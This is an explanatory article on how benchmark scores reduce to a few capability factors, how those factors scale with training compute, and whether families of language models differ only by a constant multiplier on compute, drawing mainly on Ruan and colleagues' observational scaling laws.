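# Capability factors and differences in compute efficiency between families of language models

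## What would it mean for training compute to fix an AI model's capability?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Its developer starts with a network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and feeds it an enormous amount of text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), changing the parameters slightly after each batch to improve its predictions. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. Models trained with more compute generally score higher on tests, and a model that beats its rivals at mathematics usually beats them at general knowledge and programming as well. Because the scores move together, researchers can condense many of them into a few summary numbers, called capability factors, and study how those factors depend on compute. The relationship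 varies by developer, and some get much more capability than others from the same number of operations.

### Counting the operations

Researchers usually estimate training compute from two facts, the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

C ≈ 6ND

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explained where the 6 comes from. When the network makes a prediction, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, for a total of 2 operations. Working out how to change each parameter afterwards takes about twice as much computation, which adds 4 more. Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens. *UberWeb* (2026), a study of multilingual training data, uses this rule to put the model's training compute at 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOPs.

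The rule is approximate because it omits operations whose number depends on how much text the model takes in at once. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a test bed for methods of studying scaling, keeps the 6 but replaces N with a longer sum that includes these operations. Some newer models send each token through only part of the network. For these models, N counts only the parameters each token uses, which is 13 billion out of 400 billion for one model on the *UberWeb* list.

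A bigger omission is post-training, which is all training after the first pass over a large text corpus. Compute figures for published models often leave it out. It includes further training on worked examples and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the developer's software strengthens whatever led to good answers. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) budgets for these stages separately. It counts roughly 10 operations per parameter for each token that a model writes during reinforcement learning: 2 to write the token, 2 to check it against a reference model and 6 to learn from it.

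A scaling law is a formula that predicts performance from scale, with constants that researchers fit to models they have already trained. Kaplan and colleagues trained networks of up to 1.5 billion parameters and tracked their loss, which is higher when a model gives a lower probability to the token that comes next. Loss followed a power law, so multiplying the compute by a given factor always cut the loss by the same percentage. With their fitted exponent of 0.050, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%.

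That holds only if the developer divides the compute sensibly between parameters and tokens, and advice on how to do so soon changed. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger network. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) recommends increasing parameters and tokens at nearly the same rate. One of its estimates pairs 1 billion parameters with 20 billion tokens, and 1 trillion parameters with 26.5 trillion tokens. Qwen3-8B was trained on far more text, at 4,500 tokens per parameter, which can be justified because a small model is cheaper to run after training. Two models can therefore have the same C and different losses even if their developers used identical data and code. Some of one developer's apparent advantage in efficiency may come only from how it divided its compute.

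### From operations to test scores

Most people care more about what a model can do than about its loss. They usually measure this with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers on which a model scores between 0 and 1. This score can't keep rising linearly with the logarithm of compute. If each tenfold increase in compute added 0.2, a model trained with enough compute would score above 1.

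The standard remedy is the logistic curve, an S-shaped function that converts any number x, however large or small, into a number between 0 and 1:

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The curve is at 2% when x = −4, reaches 50% at x = 0, and has flattened out at 98% by x = 4. Kearns (2026) reports in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that Owen tried several ways of predicting benchmark scores from the logarithm of compute in 2024, and that this curve gave the most accurate results. For multiple-choice tests with four options, the curve has to start from 25%, because a model can get that score by guessing.

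*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used the same curve to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. Each model gets a capability and each benchmark a difficulty. Here x is the capability minus the difficulty, multiplied by a constant for the benchmark, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. At the flat ends of the curve, models with different capabilities get nearly the same score. GPT-2 was clearly better than the original GPT, for example, but both would score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems.

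Researchers who relate capability to compute usually group models into families. A family is a set of models of different sizes that one developer built with nearly the same recipe, such as Meta's Llama-2 at 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Within a family, compute is almost the only thing that changes. If a family's members fall on a straight line when capability is plotted against the logarithm of compute, the line's slope and intercept describe the whole family. The slope is how fast capability rises with log compute, and the intercept is the capability at a fixed reference amount of compute.

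### One number from many scores

When many benchmarks give slightly different results, the most common way to get a capability number from them is principal component analysis. It finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that varies most from model to model. The four models below and their percentage scores are invented.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Programming | Component | Scores rebuilt from the component |
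|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 55 | 34 | 18 | −27 | 51, 32, 22 |
| B | 53 | 42 | 38 | −9 | 57, 44, 34 |
| C | 59 | 54 | 50 | 9 | 63, 56, 46 |
| D | 73 | 70 | 54 | 27 | 69, 68, 58 |
| Average | 60 | 50 | 40 | 0 | 60, 50, 40 |

Subtracting each benchmark's average leaves model D with 13, 20 and 14. The component is a weighted sum of these differences. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise bigger weights alone could make the sum vary more. For this table, the best weights are 1/3 for knowledge and 2/3 each for mathematics and programming, so D's component is (13 + 40 + 28) / 3 = 27. Multiplying 27 by each weight and adding back the averages gives D rebuilt scores of 69, 68 and 58. Every rebuilt score in the table is within 4 points of the original, and the single component accounts for 92% of the variance, which is the total squared distance of the scores from their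 averages.

A benchmark's loading is the weight that connects it to a component or factor. When the largest factor has positive loadings on all or nearly all benchmarks, as here, researchers call it the general factor. Knowledge has the smallest loading in the example because its scores are the least spread out. Many analysts first rescale every benchmark to the same spread so that differences in spread don't affect the loadings.

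The remaining 8% follows a pattern. Models A and D score higher on knowledge and lower on programming than the first component implies, and the reverse is true of B and C. Adding a second component, with loadings of 2/3, 1/3 and −2/3, would capture that pattern and reproduce the table exactly.

Real tables look surprisingly similar. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, analysed 77 models from 21 families and found that the first component accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, found 79.4% using a July 2026 leaderboard with much newer models and mostly different benchmarks.

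Some researchers prefer to estimate a latent factor rather than a principal component. A principal component is a sum calculated from the scores, so it includes the quirks of individual benchmarks, such as an odd answer format. A latent factor is an unobserved quantity that researchers assume causes only what the scores have in common. They model each benchmark's quirks with a separate error term.

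### The single-axis claim

Suppose now that a single number really did settle what a model can do, and that one could calculate it from the model's compute. In its strict form this single-axis claim reads:

score of model m on task i = Gᵢ(k × Cₘ)

Here Cₘ is the model's training compute, k is a constant for its family, and Gᵢ is a rising curve that belongs to the task and is the same for every family. Anyone who knew the curves, a model's family and its compute could fill in its score on every task. The claim has three parts:

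1. One factor is enough to predict scores on all tasks.
2. Within a family, that factor rises regularly with compute.
3. Families differ only by a constant multiplier on compute.

Any one of these can be false while the other two hold.

Part 1 is about prediction, so showing that one component explains a large share of the variance does not establish it. In the invented table, the first component explains 92% of the variance, but a new task that rewarded programming and penalised reliance on memorised facts might depend almost entirely on the second. The first would then be useless for predicting scores on that task. Zhu's data show a milder version of this problem. Parallel analysis, which keeps only factors larger than those found in random data of the same shape, kept just one. Yet with the best-fitting linear methods, several factors predicted scores on a left-out benchmark somewhat better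 than one did. Ho and colleagues, who build on the assumption that one number captures capability, write that this is "of course not the case" and adopt it for simplicity. That is reasonable if the errors are small, so part 1 depends on how large they are, and on which tasks.

Part 2 concerns one family at a time. It would fail if capability jumped or levelled off at some size, or if a developer gave its larger models better data or more post-training. All skills in such a family might still move together, so part 1 could still hold, but training compute would be a poor guide to the level of those skills.

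Multiplying a family's training compute by a constant shifts its line sideways on a plot of capability against the logarithm of compute, but doesn't change the line's slope. If two families' lines have different slopes, no constant can convert one family's compute into the other's, even when capability rises steadily in both. For example, two lines might cross at 10²³ FLOPs, with each tenfold increase in compute adding 10 points of capability in the first family and 15 in the second. The second family would then need about twice as much compute to match a model the first trained with 10²² FLOPs, but less than half as much to match one trained with 10²⁴.

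Ruan and colleagues' equations allow families to differ in more ways than the single-axis claim does. They generally use three components, and each family has its own slope and intercept on each component. The single-axis claim is the special case with one component and equal slopes. Ruan and colleagues also write that families vary only in how efficiently they convert compute into capabilities, which is easy to read as a defense of the whole claim. Their data most directly support part 2, because within the families they plotted, a straight line in log compute accounts for more than 90% of the variation in the first component.

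They also introduced a unit called equivalent compute, which is the compute that a chosen reference family, in their case Llama-2, would need to match a model on a given task. If the single-axis claim were true, a model would have the same equivalent compute on every task.

The claim matters because some forecasts of AI progress use a single number, effective compute, to estimate the share of human work that AI can do. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by a factor representing better algorithms and data. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, guessed that going from AI that can readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can perform all of them would take about 10,000 times more effective compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model from the research group Epoch AI, treats effective compute as a "sufficient statistic" for AI capabilities,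 meaning that no other information about the inputs is needed to predict them. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), the automated share of AI research is a logistic function of the logarithm of effective compute, and moving from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times more effective compute. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) sets the amount required for human-level AI by extrapolating a benchmark trend. All four rely on something close to the single-axis claim, at least for the leading models whose progress they project. If the claim is badly wrong, the same increase in effective compute could automate much of programming but very little of another job, depending on how the developer achieved the increase. The *GATE* paper lists as a limitation that effective compute reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension.

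## How are a few capability factors extracted from benchmark scores?

Few researchers can afford to train enough models for their own scaling law, and public families usually have only three to five sizes, too few for reliable forecasts. Ruan and colleagues instead pooled existing models from many families. They called the result an observational scaling law because it comes from observing finished models rather than training new ones. Traditional scaling laws need separate coefficients for every family, as Kearns explains, but the observational method uses one set of weights to turn any model's benchmark scores into capability numbers.

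### Three equations

Each model has a short list of capability numbers, S, usually three of them. The first equation connects S to the benchmarks:

score on benchmark i ≈ γᵢ · S

The score here is the difference from the benchmark's average over all models. γᵢ lists that benchmark's loadings, and the dot means to multiply each loading by the matching capability number and add the results. The scores in the invented table were rebuilt using this equation with a single component.

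The second equation connects S to training compute:

S ≈ θ × log C + ν

Here θ and ν list the family's slopes and intercepts, one of each for every capability number.

The third equation gives the score on a new task, one that played no part in calculating S:

score on new task ≈ σ(β · S + α)

The weights β and the constant α are specific to the task, and σ is the logistic curve. Ruan and colleagues also let the curve start slightly above zero, but this made no difference in most of their fits.

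The family appears only in the second equation. Two models with the same S should therefore get the same score on every task, even if one developer used ten times as much compute as the other. Putting the second equation into the third gives

score on new task ≈ σ((β · θ) × log C + β · ν + α)

For a single family, this is just the logistic curve in log compute that Owen fitted. It also converts any model's predicted performance into equivalent compute, measured in Llama-2 FLOPs.

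Compute also appears only in the second equation. Predicting a score with the third requires the model's benchmark results but not its training compute, as Ruan and colleagues noted in a July 2024 revision of their paper. They could therefore include GPT-4, whose compute OpenAI has not published. It also means that most of their predictions estimate an existing model's score on one test from its scores on others. Forecasting the scores of a model that hasn't been trained yet also requires the second equation, with the right slopes and intercepts for its family.

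### The benchmarks and the components

The main dataset holds the scores of the 77 models on eight benchmarks. All the models are base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. They include general-purpose families such as Llama-2, families trained mostly on code such as StarCoder, and the multilingual family BLOOM. Most scores came from public leaderboards, and the researchers ran the missing tests themselves with standard software. Less than 1% of the scores were still missing, and the researchers filled them in with values rebuilt from the first component.

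Together, the first three components account for about 97% of the variance, up from nearly 80% for the first alone. Ruan and colleagues named the three general, reasoning and programming capability, on the basis of these loadings:

| Benchmark | What it tests | General | Reasoning | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Mathematical word problems | 0.55 | 0.43 | −0.35 |
| MMLU | General knowledge | 0.45 | 0.12 | −0.32 |
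| HellaSwag | Common sense | 0.38 | −0.62 | 0.10 |
| HumanEval | Programming | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.83 |
| ARC-C | Common sense | 0.34 | −0.30 | 0.04 |
| Winogrande | Common sense | 0.24 | −0.30 | 0.00 |
| XWinograd | Common sense in several languages | 0.21 | −0.19 | 0.09 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common falsehoods | 0.08 | 0.19 | −0.27 |

The first component has a positive loading on every benchmark, so it is a general factor. Its loading on TruthfulQA is very small, though. TruthfulQA scores vary less than scores on most of the other benchmarks, and the researchers did not rescale the benchmarks to the same spread. In some families, TruthfulQA scores fall as models grow. In OPT, an early family from Meta, they fall from 43% at 125 million parameters to 35% at 66 billion.

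The second component is high for models that are good at mathematics and programming relative to their common sense. It can be interpreted as "reasoning", but it may largely reflect how hard the benchmarks are. The first equation is linear, whereas real scores flatten out near the bottom and top of their range. Small models can make progress on HellaSwag, while scores on GSM8K and HumanEval stay near zero until models are much stronger. From the smallest to the largest OPT model, the HellaSwag score rises from 31% to 76% and the HumanEval score from 0% to 1%, so the second component falls. Llama-2 already scores 78% on HellaSwag at 7 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model scores 10 points higher on HellaSwag and 17 points higher on HumanEval, so the component rises.

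Other families fit the same pattern. The second component falls with compute in Pythia, BLOOM, GPT-Neo/J and XGLM, which are all weak by the standards of the sample, and rises in Llama and CodeLlama. (The sign of a principal component is arbitrary. The directions given here follow the paper's loadings, which have the opposite sign from its plots.) A single ability that improved scores on easy benchmarks first and hard ones later would produce this pattern, so the second component is weak evidence for a second ability.

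The third component is harder to explain by difficulty. DeepSeek-Coder-33B, a model trained mostly on code, beats Llama-2-70B by 51% to 30% on HumanEval, but Llama-2-70B leads by 70% to 41% on MMLU and by 87% to 60% on HellaSwag. If every score rose with a single underlying number, the same model would lead on all three benchmarks. Programming skill varies separately from other skills in this sample, partly because several of the included model families specialise in it.

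The names shouldn't be taken too seriously in any case. Ruan and colleagues also tried non-negative matrix factorisation, which doesn't allow negative loadings, and got different components from the same scores. One depends mostly on GSM8K, MMLU and HumanEval, and another on XWinograd, Winogrande and TruthfulQA. The researchers suggest calling the first reasoning and the second language understanding. Successful predictions can't show which names are right, because someone could mix the three principal components into three new ones and the third equation would make the same predictions after an adjustment to β.

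### How the components rise with compute

Ruan and colleagues plotted each component against the logarithm of compute for 12 families. They measured the fit by R², the share of the variation that a straight line explains. For the first component, R² ranges from 0.94 in Falcon to almost exactly 1 in Llama-2. Some of these lines are fitted to only three or four models, and a straight line easily fits so few points.

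The first component follows compute more closely than most single benchmarks do. Within model families, the average R² is 0.97 for the first component, 0.82 for GSM8K and 0.71 for MMLU. On MMLU, every OPT and Pythia model scores close to the 25% expected from guessing. On HellaSwag, strong models have little room to improve. Because the first component combines benchmarks that distinguish models at different levels of ability, it can separate models across at least five orders of magnitude of compute.

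Results for the other two components vary more between families. The second has an R² of 0.89 or more in eight of the 12 families, but close to zero in Falcon and Qwen1.5 because it hardly changes with compute in those two. This is consistent with the second equation, which allows a slope of zero. The fits for Llama (0.47) and StarCoder (0.28) are also poor, and their slopes are small.

The lines differ a lot between families. OPT-66B and Llama-2-7B took similar amounts of training compute, 7.1 × 10²² and 8.4 × 10²² FLOPs, but on the fitted lines their first components are −0.17 and 0.08. The two models score about the same on HellaSwag, at 76% and 78%, but OPT-66B scores much lower than Llama-2-7B on MMLU (27% and 44%) and HumanEval (1% and 13%). Training compute alone would not predict the gaps on MMLU and HumanEval.

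### Predicting stronger models from weaker ones

Fitting a table of existing scores is fairly easy, so Ruan and colleagues tested whether the equations could predict the performance of stronger models. They extracted the components and fitted the curves using only the 47 models with no more training compute than Llama-2-7B, and held out the other 30. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of logistic curve to raw training compute, with one curve for all families.

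The first tests used tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of problems for language models. Wei and colleagues had called some of the abilities these tasks measure "emergent", meaning that small models lacked them and larger models seemed to gain them suddenly. Ruan and colleagues suspected that the gains looked sudden partly because too few models had been tested. If a study has only five models spread over many orders of magnitude of compute, a smooth but steep curve can look like a jump.

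They chose four such tasks: unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit numbers. For the two arithmetic tasks, they made the test harder by lowering the compute limit to a quarter of the usual level and leaving GSM8K out of the components. Otherwise, many of the weaker models would already have had near-perfect scores.

They also predicted scores on GSM8K itself, again without using it in the components, and compared three ways of prompting. In the first, the model answers directly. In chain-of-thought prompting, worked examples lead it to write out its reasoning before answering. The third, self-consistency, samples five chains of thought and takes the most common answer.

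The table converts the published squared errors on held-out models into typical errors (root mean square), in percentage points.

| Task | Raw compute | One component | Three components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word unscrambling | 11 | 16 | 5 |
| Persian questions | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Three-digit subtraction | 27 | 60 | 13 |
| Two-digit multiplication | 33 | 25 | 11 |
| GSM8K, direct answer | 6 | 5 | 3 |
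| GSM8K, chain of thought | 19 | 14 | 7 |
| GSM8K, self-consistency | 19 | 15 | 7 |

With three components, the prediction errors are between a third and a half of those from raw compute. The emergent abilities follow smooth curves, and data from models that score barely above chance are often enough to predict roughly where the curve will steepen. The error on subtraction is still large at 13 points, though it is half the error from raw compute.

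One component is less accurate than raw compute on word unscrambling and subtraction. This doesn't refute part 1 of the single-axis claim, that one factor is enough, because a principal component is a linear summary of scores that don't rise linearly. A single factor connected to each benchmark by its own curve might do better, but this comparison doesn't test that. The results also look slightly better than they should, because the researchers chose three components partly based on accuracy in these experiments. Adding a fourth increased the error by at least 40% on six of the seven tasks in the table above, and by less on the seventh, Persian questions.

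The method can predict the value of a technique such as chain of thought. According to the fitted curves, a model equivalent to a Llama-2 trained with 10²³ FLOPs gets 7% on GSM8K by answering directly and 19% with chain of thought. At 10²⁴ FLOPs, the figures are 18% and 64%. The gain grows from 12 points to 46, so testing only the weaker model would badly underestimate how much chain of thought helps the stronger one.

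Ruan and colleagues ran a more ambitious test on two collections of agent benchmarks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, which require a model to take a series of actions. This time the models were instruction-tuned, so the researchers calculated new components, the top three of which accounted for 98.6% of the variance. They held out GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench and GPT-4 on AgentBoard, then predicted the held-out scores from weaker models. The typical error was about 1.5 points on AgentBench and 6 on AgentBoard.

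These results are impressive, but they come from very few held-out models. When the researchers instead held out a fifth of the models on AgentBench, the error grew to about 8 points and the predictions tended to be too low. The researchers could not test raw compute as a predictor for comparison because the developers of GPT-4 and Claude 2 had not disclosed how much they used. HumanEval has the largest weight in the fitted formulas for both agent benchmarks, which shows that programming ability and agent performance are correlated among these models. It doesn't establish the researchers' conclusion that programming ability drives agent performance. Training a model on short programming exercises could raise its HumanEval score without making it a better agent.

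Accuracy also depends on which models go into the fit. Ruan and colleagues used a standard criterion from the design of experiments to pick 12 of the 47 weaker models to represent the rest. Fitting to these 12 gave a typical error of 11 points on GSM8K with chain of thought, compared with 7 for the full set. One random draw of 12 models gave an error of 23 points, and one random draw of 20 gave 40. This method can therefore save a lot of testing, but only if researchers choose models from a varied set of families.

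### Why raw compute does worse

The curve for raw compute predicts poorly because it averages over families as different as OPT and Llama-2. For GSM8K with chain of thought, the fitted curve doesn't reach 50% until about 8 × 10²⁷ FLOPs, more than a thousand times the compute of Llama-3-70B, the most heavily trained model in the sample whose compute is known. The best held-out models had already passed 50%. Many of them came from newer families with better training recipes, so a trend based largely on older, less efficient models greatly underestimated their performance.

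This is good evidence against using unadjusted compute as the axis of capability, but much weaker evidence against the single-axis claim, which gives each family its own multiplier. The comparison curve left out these multipliers. Including them would have moved OPT and Llama-2 apart and could have removed much of the error.

The success of the components supports the idea that families share the same capability factors, because the weights and curves came from weak models yet worked for stronger models from other developers. If each family had combined its skills in a completely different way, its scores on eight benchmarks would have been little help in predicting its score on a ninth. However, the comparison with raw compute favored the components. Benchmark scores reflect whatever a developer gained from better data or a better design, and raw compute does not, so one would expect eight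 test results to predict another test result better than training compute does.

Shared factors can also only cover skills that the benchmarks test. On a task that involves writing words in the phonetic alphabet, predictions from the three components were off by 31 points. That is a poor forecast, though better than predictions from raw compute, which were off by 65. Ruan and colleagues suggest that none of their benchmarks captured the necessary skill. They also did not correct for contamination, which happens when benchmark questions leak into a model's training text. Contamination would inflate a model's capability numbers, and the model might then do worse than predicted on a new task.

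Raw compute sometimes predicted scores better than the components did. With the usual compute limit, it predicted three-digit subtraction to within 5 points, against 18 for the components. On Persian questions, the components' squared error, averaged over many compute limits, was about twice that of raw compute. Raw compute was also more accurate on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-Bench tasks, when models used chain of thought (6 points against 10). The researchers were surprised that it did reasonably well there and suggested that averaging over many tasks cancels out some of the noise. If so, compute may predict broad averages better than it predicts particular skills.

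### Newer models and harder benchmarks

Researchers who can see the held-out results may adjust their methods until the predictions look good. To prevent this, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to check them on models that did not exist yet. In July they corrected a minor error, which changed the numbers slightly. By September 1st they had collected 20 new models, including Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2-72B.

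The formulas held up fairly well. With the new models included in the test, the three components had a typical error of 6 points on word unscrambling (compared with 11 for raw compute), 6 on Persian questions (14), 11 on subtraction (25) and 10 on multiplication (35). On GSM8K with chain of thought, the components' error was 8 points and raw compute's was 21. The weakest of the preregistered GSM8K forecasts was for direct answers, where the components' error nearly doubled from 3 points to 5, still below raw compute's 9. This is the paper's most convincing test, because nobody could have tuned the formulas to models that had not come out.

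The researchers also fitted new curves for three harder benchmarks: GPQA (graduate-level science questions), the most difficult level of the MATH competition problems, and BIG-Bench Hard. Predictions from the components were again more accurate, with errors of 3, 5 and 4 points respectively, compared with 5, 11 and 16. The GPQA result is less impressive than it looks because even the best models scored only about 20% after adjustment for guessing, which left little room for a large error.

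Five of the original eight benchmarks can do little to separate today's leading models. Ruan and colleagues already described HellaSwag and Winogrande as saturating for large models, meaning that scores were too close to the ceiling to tell those models apart. The GPT-4 scores they collected from 2023 were 96% on ARC-C, 95% on HellaSwag, 88% on Winogrande, 86% on MMLU and 87% to 90% on HumanEval, and today's leading models are far stronger than that version of GPT-4. If every model gets nearly the same score on a benchmark, the remaining differences are mostly noise and mistakes in the answer key.

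Applying the method to current models therefore requires replacing most of the benchmarks. This changes the loadings and units of every component, so a capability number from 2024 isn't directly comparable with one from 2026. Zhu's analysis of the July 2026 leaderboard found a first component of almost the same size, which extends the first equation to newer models. The preregistered tests of the third equation cover models only up to September 2024, before developers began to rely heavily on reinforcement learning to teach models to reason.

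## When does a family's efficiency amount to a multiplier on compute?

The second equation, S ≈ θ × log C + ν, gives each family a slope θ and an intercept ν for each of the three components, which makes six numbers per family. Under the single-axis claim, each family has only one, the multiplier k. Whether k can replace all six depends on how the slopes and intercepts of different families are related.

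### The condition

Suppose that multipliers do work. Two models with the same k × C must then have the same capability numbers S, whichever families they come from. Multiplying compute by k adds log k to its logarithm. Writing a for log k, S can depend only on the sum log C + a, and because the second equation is linear it must have the form

S = ν + θ × (log C + a)

Here ν and θ are the same for all families, and only a differs. Multiplying out gives slopes of θ and intercepts of ν + aθ, so all families must have the same slopes, and their intercepts can differ only in proportion to those slopes. If ten times the compute adds 0.3 to one component and 0.1 to another, a more efficient family's lead on the first component must be three times its lead on the second.

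The condition is easier to see on a plot of one component against another. As compute grows, each family moves along a straight line. A multiplier moves a family's models forward or backward along the line, but not off it. The choice of components doesn't matter, because mixing the three components into three new ones turns straight lines into other straight lines, and families that shared a line still share one.

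Families can also share a line and move along it at different speeds. If a family's slopes are all r times the reference family's, then

S = ν + θ × (r × log C + a)

Effective compute still determines all of a model's capabilities, but it is no longer a constant multiple of actual compute, C. With logarithms to base 10, effective compute is 10ᵃ × Cʳ, so the multiplier is 10ᵃ × Cʳ⁻¹. The multiplier grows with compute if r is above 1 and shrinks if r is below 1.

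No single number works for all tasks if the families' lines are different, which happens when their slopes are in different proportions or their intercepts differ by amounts that aren't proportional to the slopes.

### Four invented families

The families below have two capability factors. To keep the numbers small, x stands for log₁₀ C − 22, so x is 0 at 10²² FLOPs and rises by 1 with each tenfold increase in compute. The last two columns show the compute family A would need to match the model, divided by the compute the model used.

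| Family | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Multiplier on factor 1 | Multiplier on factor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x | 0.5x | 1 | 1 |
| B | x + 0.3 | 0.5x + 0.15 | 2 | 2 |
| C | x + 0.3 | 0.5x − 0.2 | 2 | 0.4 |
| D | 1.2x − 0.2 | 0.6x − 0.1 | 0.63 at x = 0, 2.5 at x = 3 | 0.63 at x = 0, 2.5 at x = 3 |

Family B meets the condition. Its leads over family A, 0.3 on factor 1 and 0.15 on factor 2, are in the same ratio as the slopes, 1 and 0.5. Replacing x with x + 0.3 in A's formulas gives B's, so B's efficiency amounts to a multiplier on compute of 10^0.3, or about 2.

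Family D is on the same line as A, since its second factor is always half its first, but its slopes are 1.2 times A's. It is behind A at 10²² FLOPs, level at 10²³ and well ahead at 10²⁵. A researcher who compared the two families using only small models would conclude that D's recipe was worse than A's.

Family C has the same slopes as A, but its line is offset from A's. On factor 1, C looks identical to B. On factor 2, A would reach C's level with 0.4 times the compute. A developer might get this result by replacing some of the general text in the training data with code.

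How efficient C is on a given task depends on the weights that the task puts on the two factors, β₁ and β₂. The task depends on β₁ × factor 1 + β₂ × factor 2. For A this sum is (β₁ + 0.5β₂)x, and for C it is higher by 0.3β₁ − 0.2β₂. Dividing C's lead by A's slope gives the multiplier:

log₁₀ (multiplier) = (0.3β₁ − 0.2β₂) / (β₁ + 0.5β₂)

| Weight on factor 1 | Weight on factor 2 | C's multiplier |
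|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.9 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 1 | −1 | 10 |

When both weights are positive, the multiplier stays between 0.4 and 2. With a negative weight, it can be far outside that range, as the last row shows. A improves slowly on such a task because its gains on one factor partly cancel its gains on the other, so it would need much more compute to match C.

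Within family A alone, or within family C alone, each factor predicts the other perfectly, so one factor can look sufficient until somebody compares families.

If the slopes have different proportions, the multiplier depends on both the task and the amount of compute. For example, a family at (1.2x, 0.5x) would always match A on factor 2, but its multiplier on factor 1 would rise from 1 at 10²² FLOPs to 4 at 10²⁵.

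### Equivalent compute

Ruan and colleagues calculate a model's equivalent compute, or "f-equivalent FLOPs" for a reference family f, in three steps:

1. Combine the model's capability numbers using the weights fitted to the task, P = β · S + α. The logistic curve turns this index P into a predicted score.
2. Fit a straight line to the reference family's models, P = w × log C + b.
3. Find the compute at which that line reaches the model's index, log C = (P − b) / w.

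CodeLlama-7B's compute multiplier relative to Llama-2 differs between tasks. Meta made the model by training Llama-2-7B further, mostly on code, which brought its total compute to 1.06 × 10²³ FLOPs. On two-digit multiplication, its index is 0.42, for a predicted score of 60%. The Llama-2 line reaches that index at about 1.6 × 10²³ FLOPs, so CodeLlama-7B performs like a Llama-2 model trained with 1.5 times as much compute. On GSM8K word problems, its index for direct answers is −2.95, for a predicted score of about 5%. The Llama-2 line reaches that index at 4.6 × 10²² FLOPs, so the multiplier is 0.44.

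The two answers differ because the formula includes β, w and b, and w and b have to be fitted again for each task. Equivalent compute is therefore always specific to a task. It can be calculated whether or not the single-axis claim is true, because a model's position on any one task is a single number, which can always be matched to a point on Llama-2's line. The claim would gain support only if the answers for different tasks agreed.

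The researchers chose Llama-2 because it was the most representative and widely used open family at the time, and its index followed log compute closely on the tasks they checked. But the family has only three models, trained with between 8.4 × 10²² and 8.4 × 10²³ FLOPs. A Llama-2 equivalent outside that tenfold range depends on the linear trend continuing.

The multiplier depends on which family's compute is used as the reference. Measured in family A's compute, B's multiplier over A is exactly 2 at every scale. Measured in D's compute, it is only 1.8, because D's factors rise faster and D needs less extra compute to gain the same 0.3. The order of the models on a task stays the same as long as the reference family improves with compute.

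Ho and colleagues faced this problem when they estimated how quickly developers as a whole were becoming more efficient, because they needed one family's slope to convert capability gains into compute savings. They estimated that efficiency grew by a factor of 5 per year using the slope of the original Llama (0.18), and by a factor of 4 using Llama-2's (0.20). The difference is small compared with the confidence intervals, which run from 2 to 10 and from 1 to 10, respectively. They also assumed that progress never changes the slope, because they lacked the data to test this.

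Ruan and colleagues expressed the predicted benefit of chain of thought in terms of each family's compute in turn. Phi, a family of small Microsoft models trained on synthetic text, starts to benefit at much lower compute than other families, but its gains then rise more slowly. DeepSeek-Coder shows a similar pattern, which resembles D in reverse. The evidence for Phi is thin, since the sample contains only two Phi models and a line always fits two points exactly.

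### Which case do real families resemble?

The table below applies Ruan and colleagues' published formulas to the benchmark scores they collected. Each entry is a model's Llama-2-equivalent compute divided by its actual compute. If families differed only by constant multipliers, all of a family's entries would be the same.

| Model | Compute (10²² FLOPs) | GSM8K, direct answer | GSM8K, chain of thought | Two-digit multiplication | BIG-Bench Hard, direct answer |
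|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 4.0 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama-65B | 55 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| BLOOM-7B | 1.5 | 0.92 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| BLOOM-176B | 39 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 11 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| CodeLlama-70B | 127 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Phi-2 | 2.3 | 27 | 56 | 12 | 50 |

The original Llama comes closest to a constant multiplier, but its entries are still roughly 30% to 50% lower for the larger model than for the smaller.

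BLOOM resembles D in reverse. The four tasks give nearly the same multiplier for each model, but the multiplier drops about tenfold from the 7-billion-parameter model to the largest. The raw scores also suggest this, since BLOOM-176B used almost ten times as much compute as Llama-7B, yet the two are within 6 points on all seven standard benchmarks other than GSM8K. Part of the drop probably comes from how the developers divided compute between parameters and training tokens. They trained the smaller model on 48 tokens per parameter and the largest on only 2. Ruan and colleagues acknowledge that efficiency may vary within a family in ways their equations leave out.

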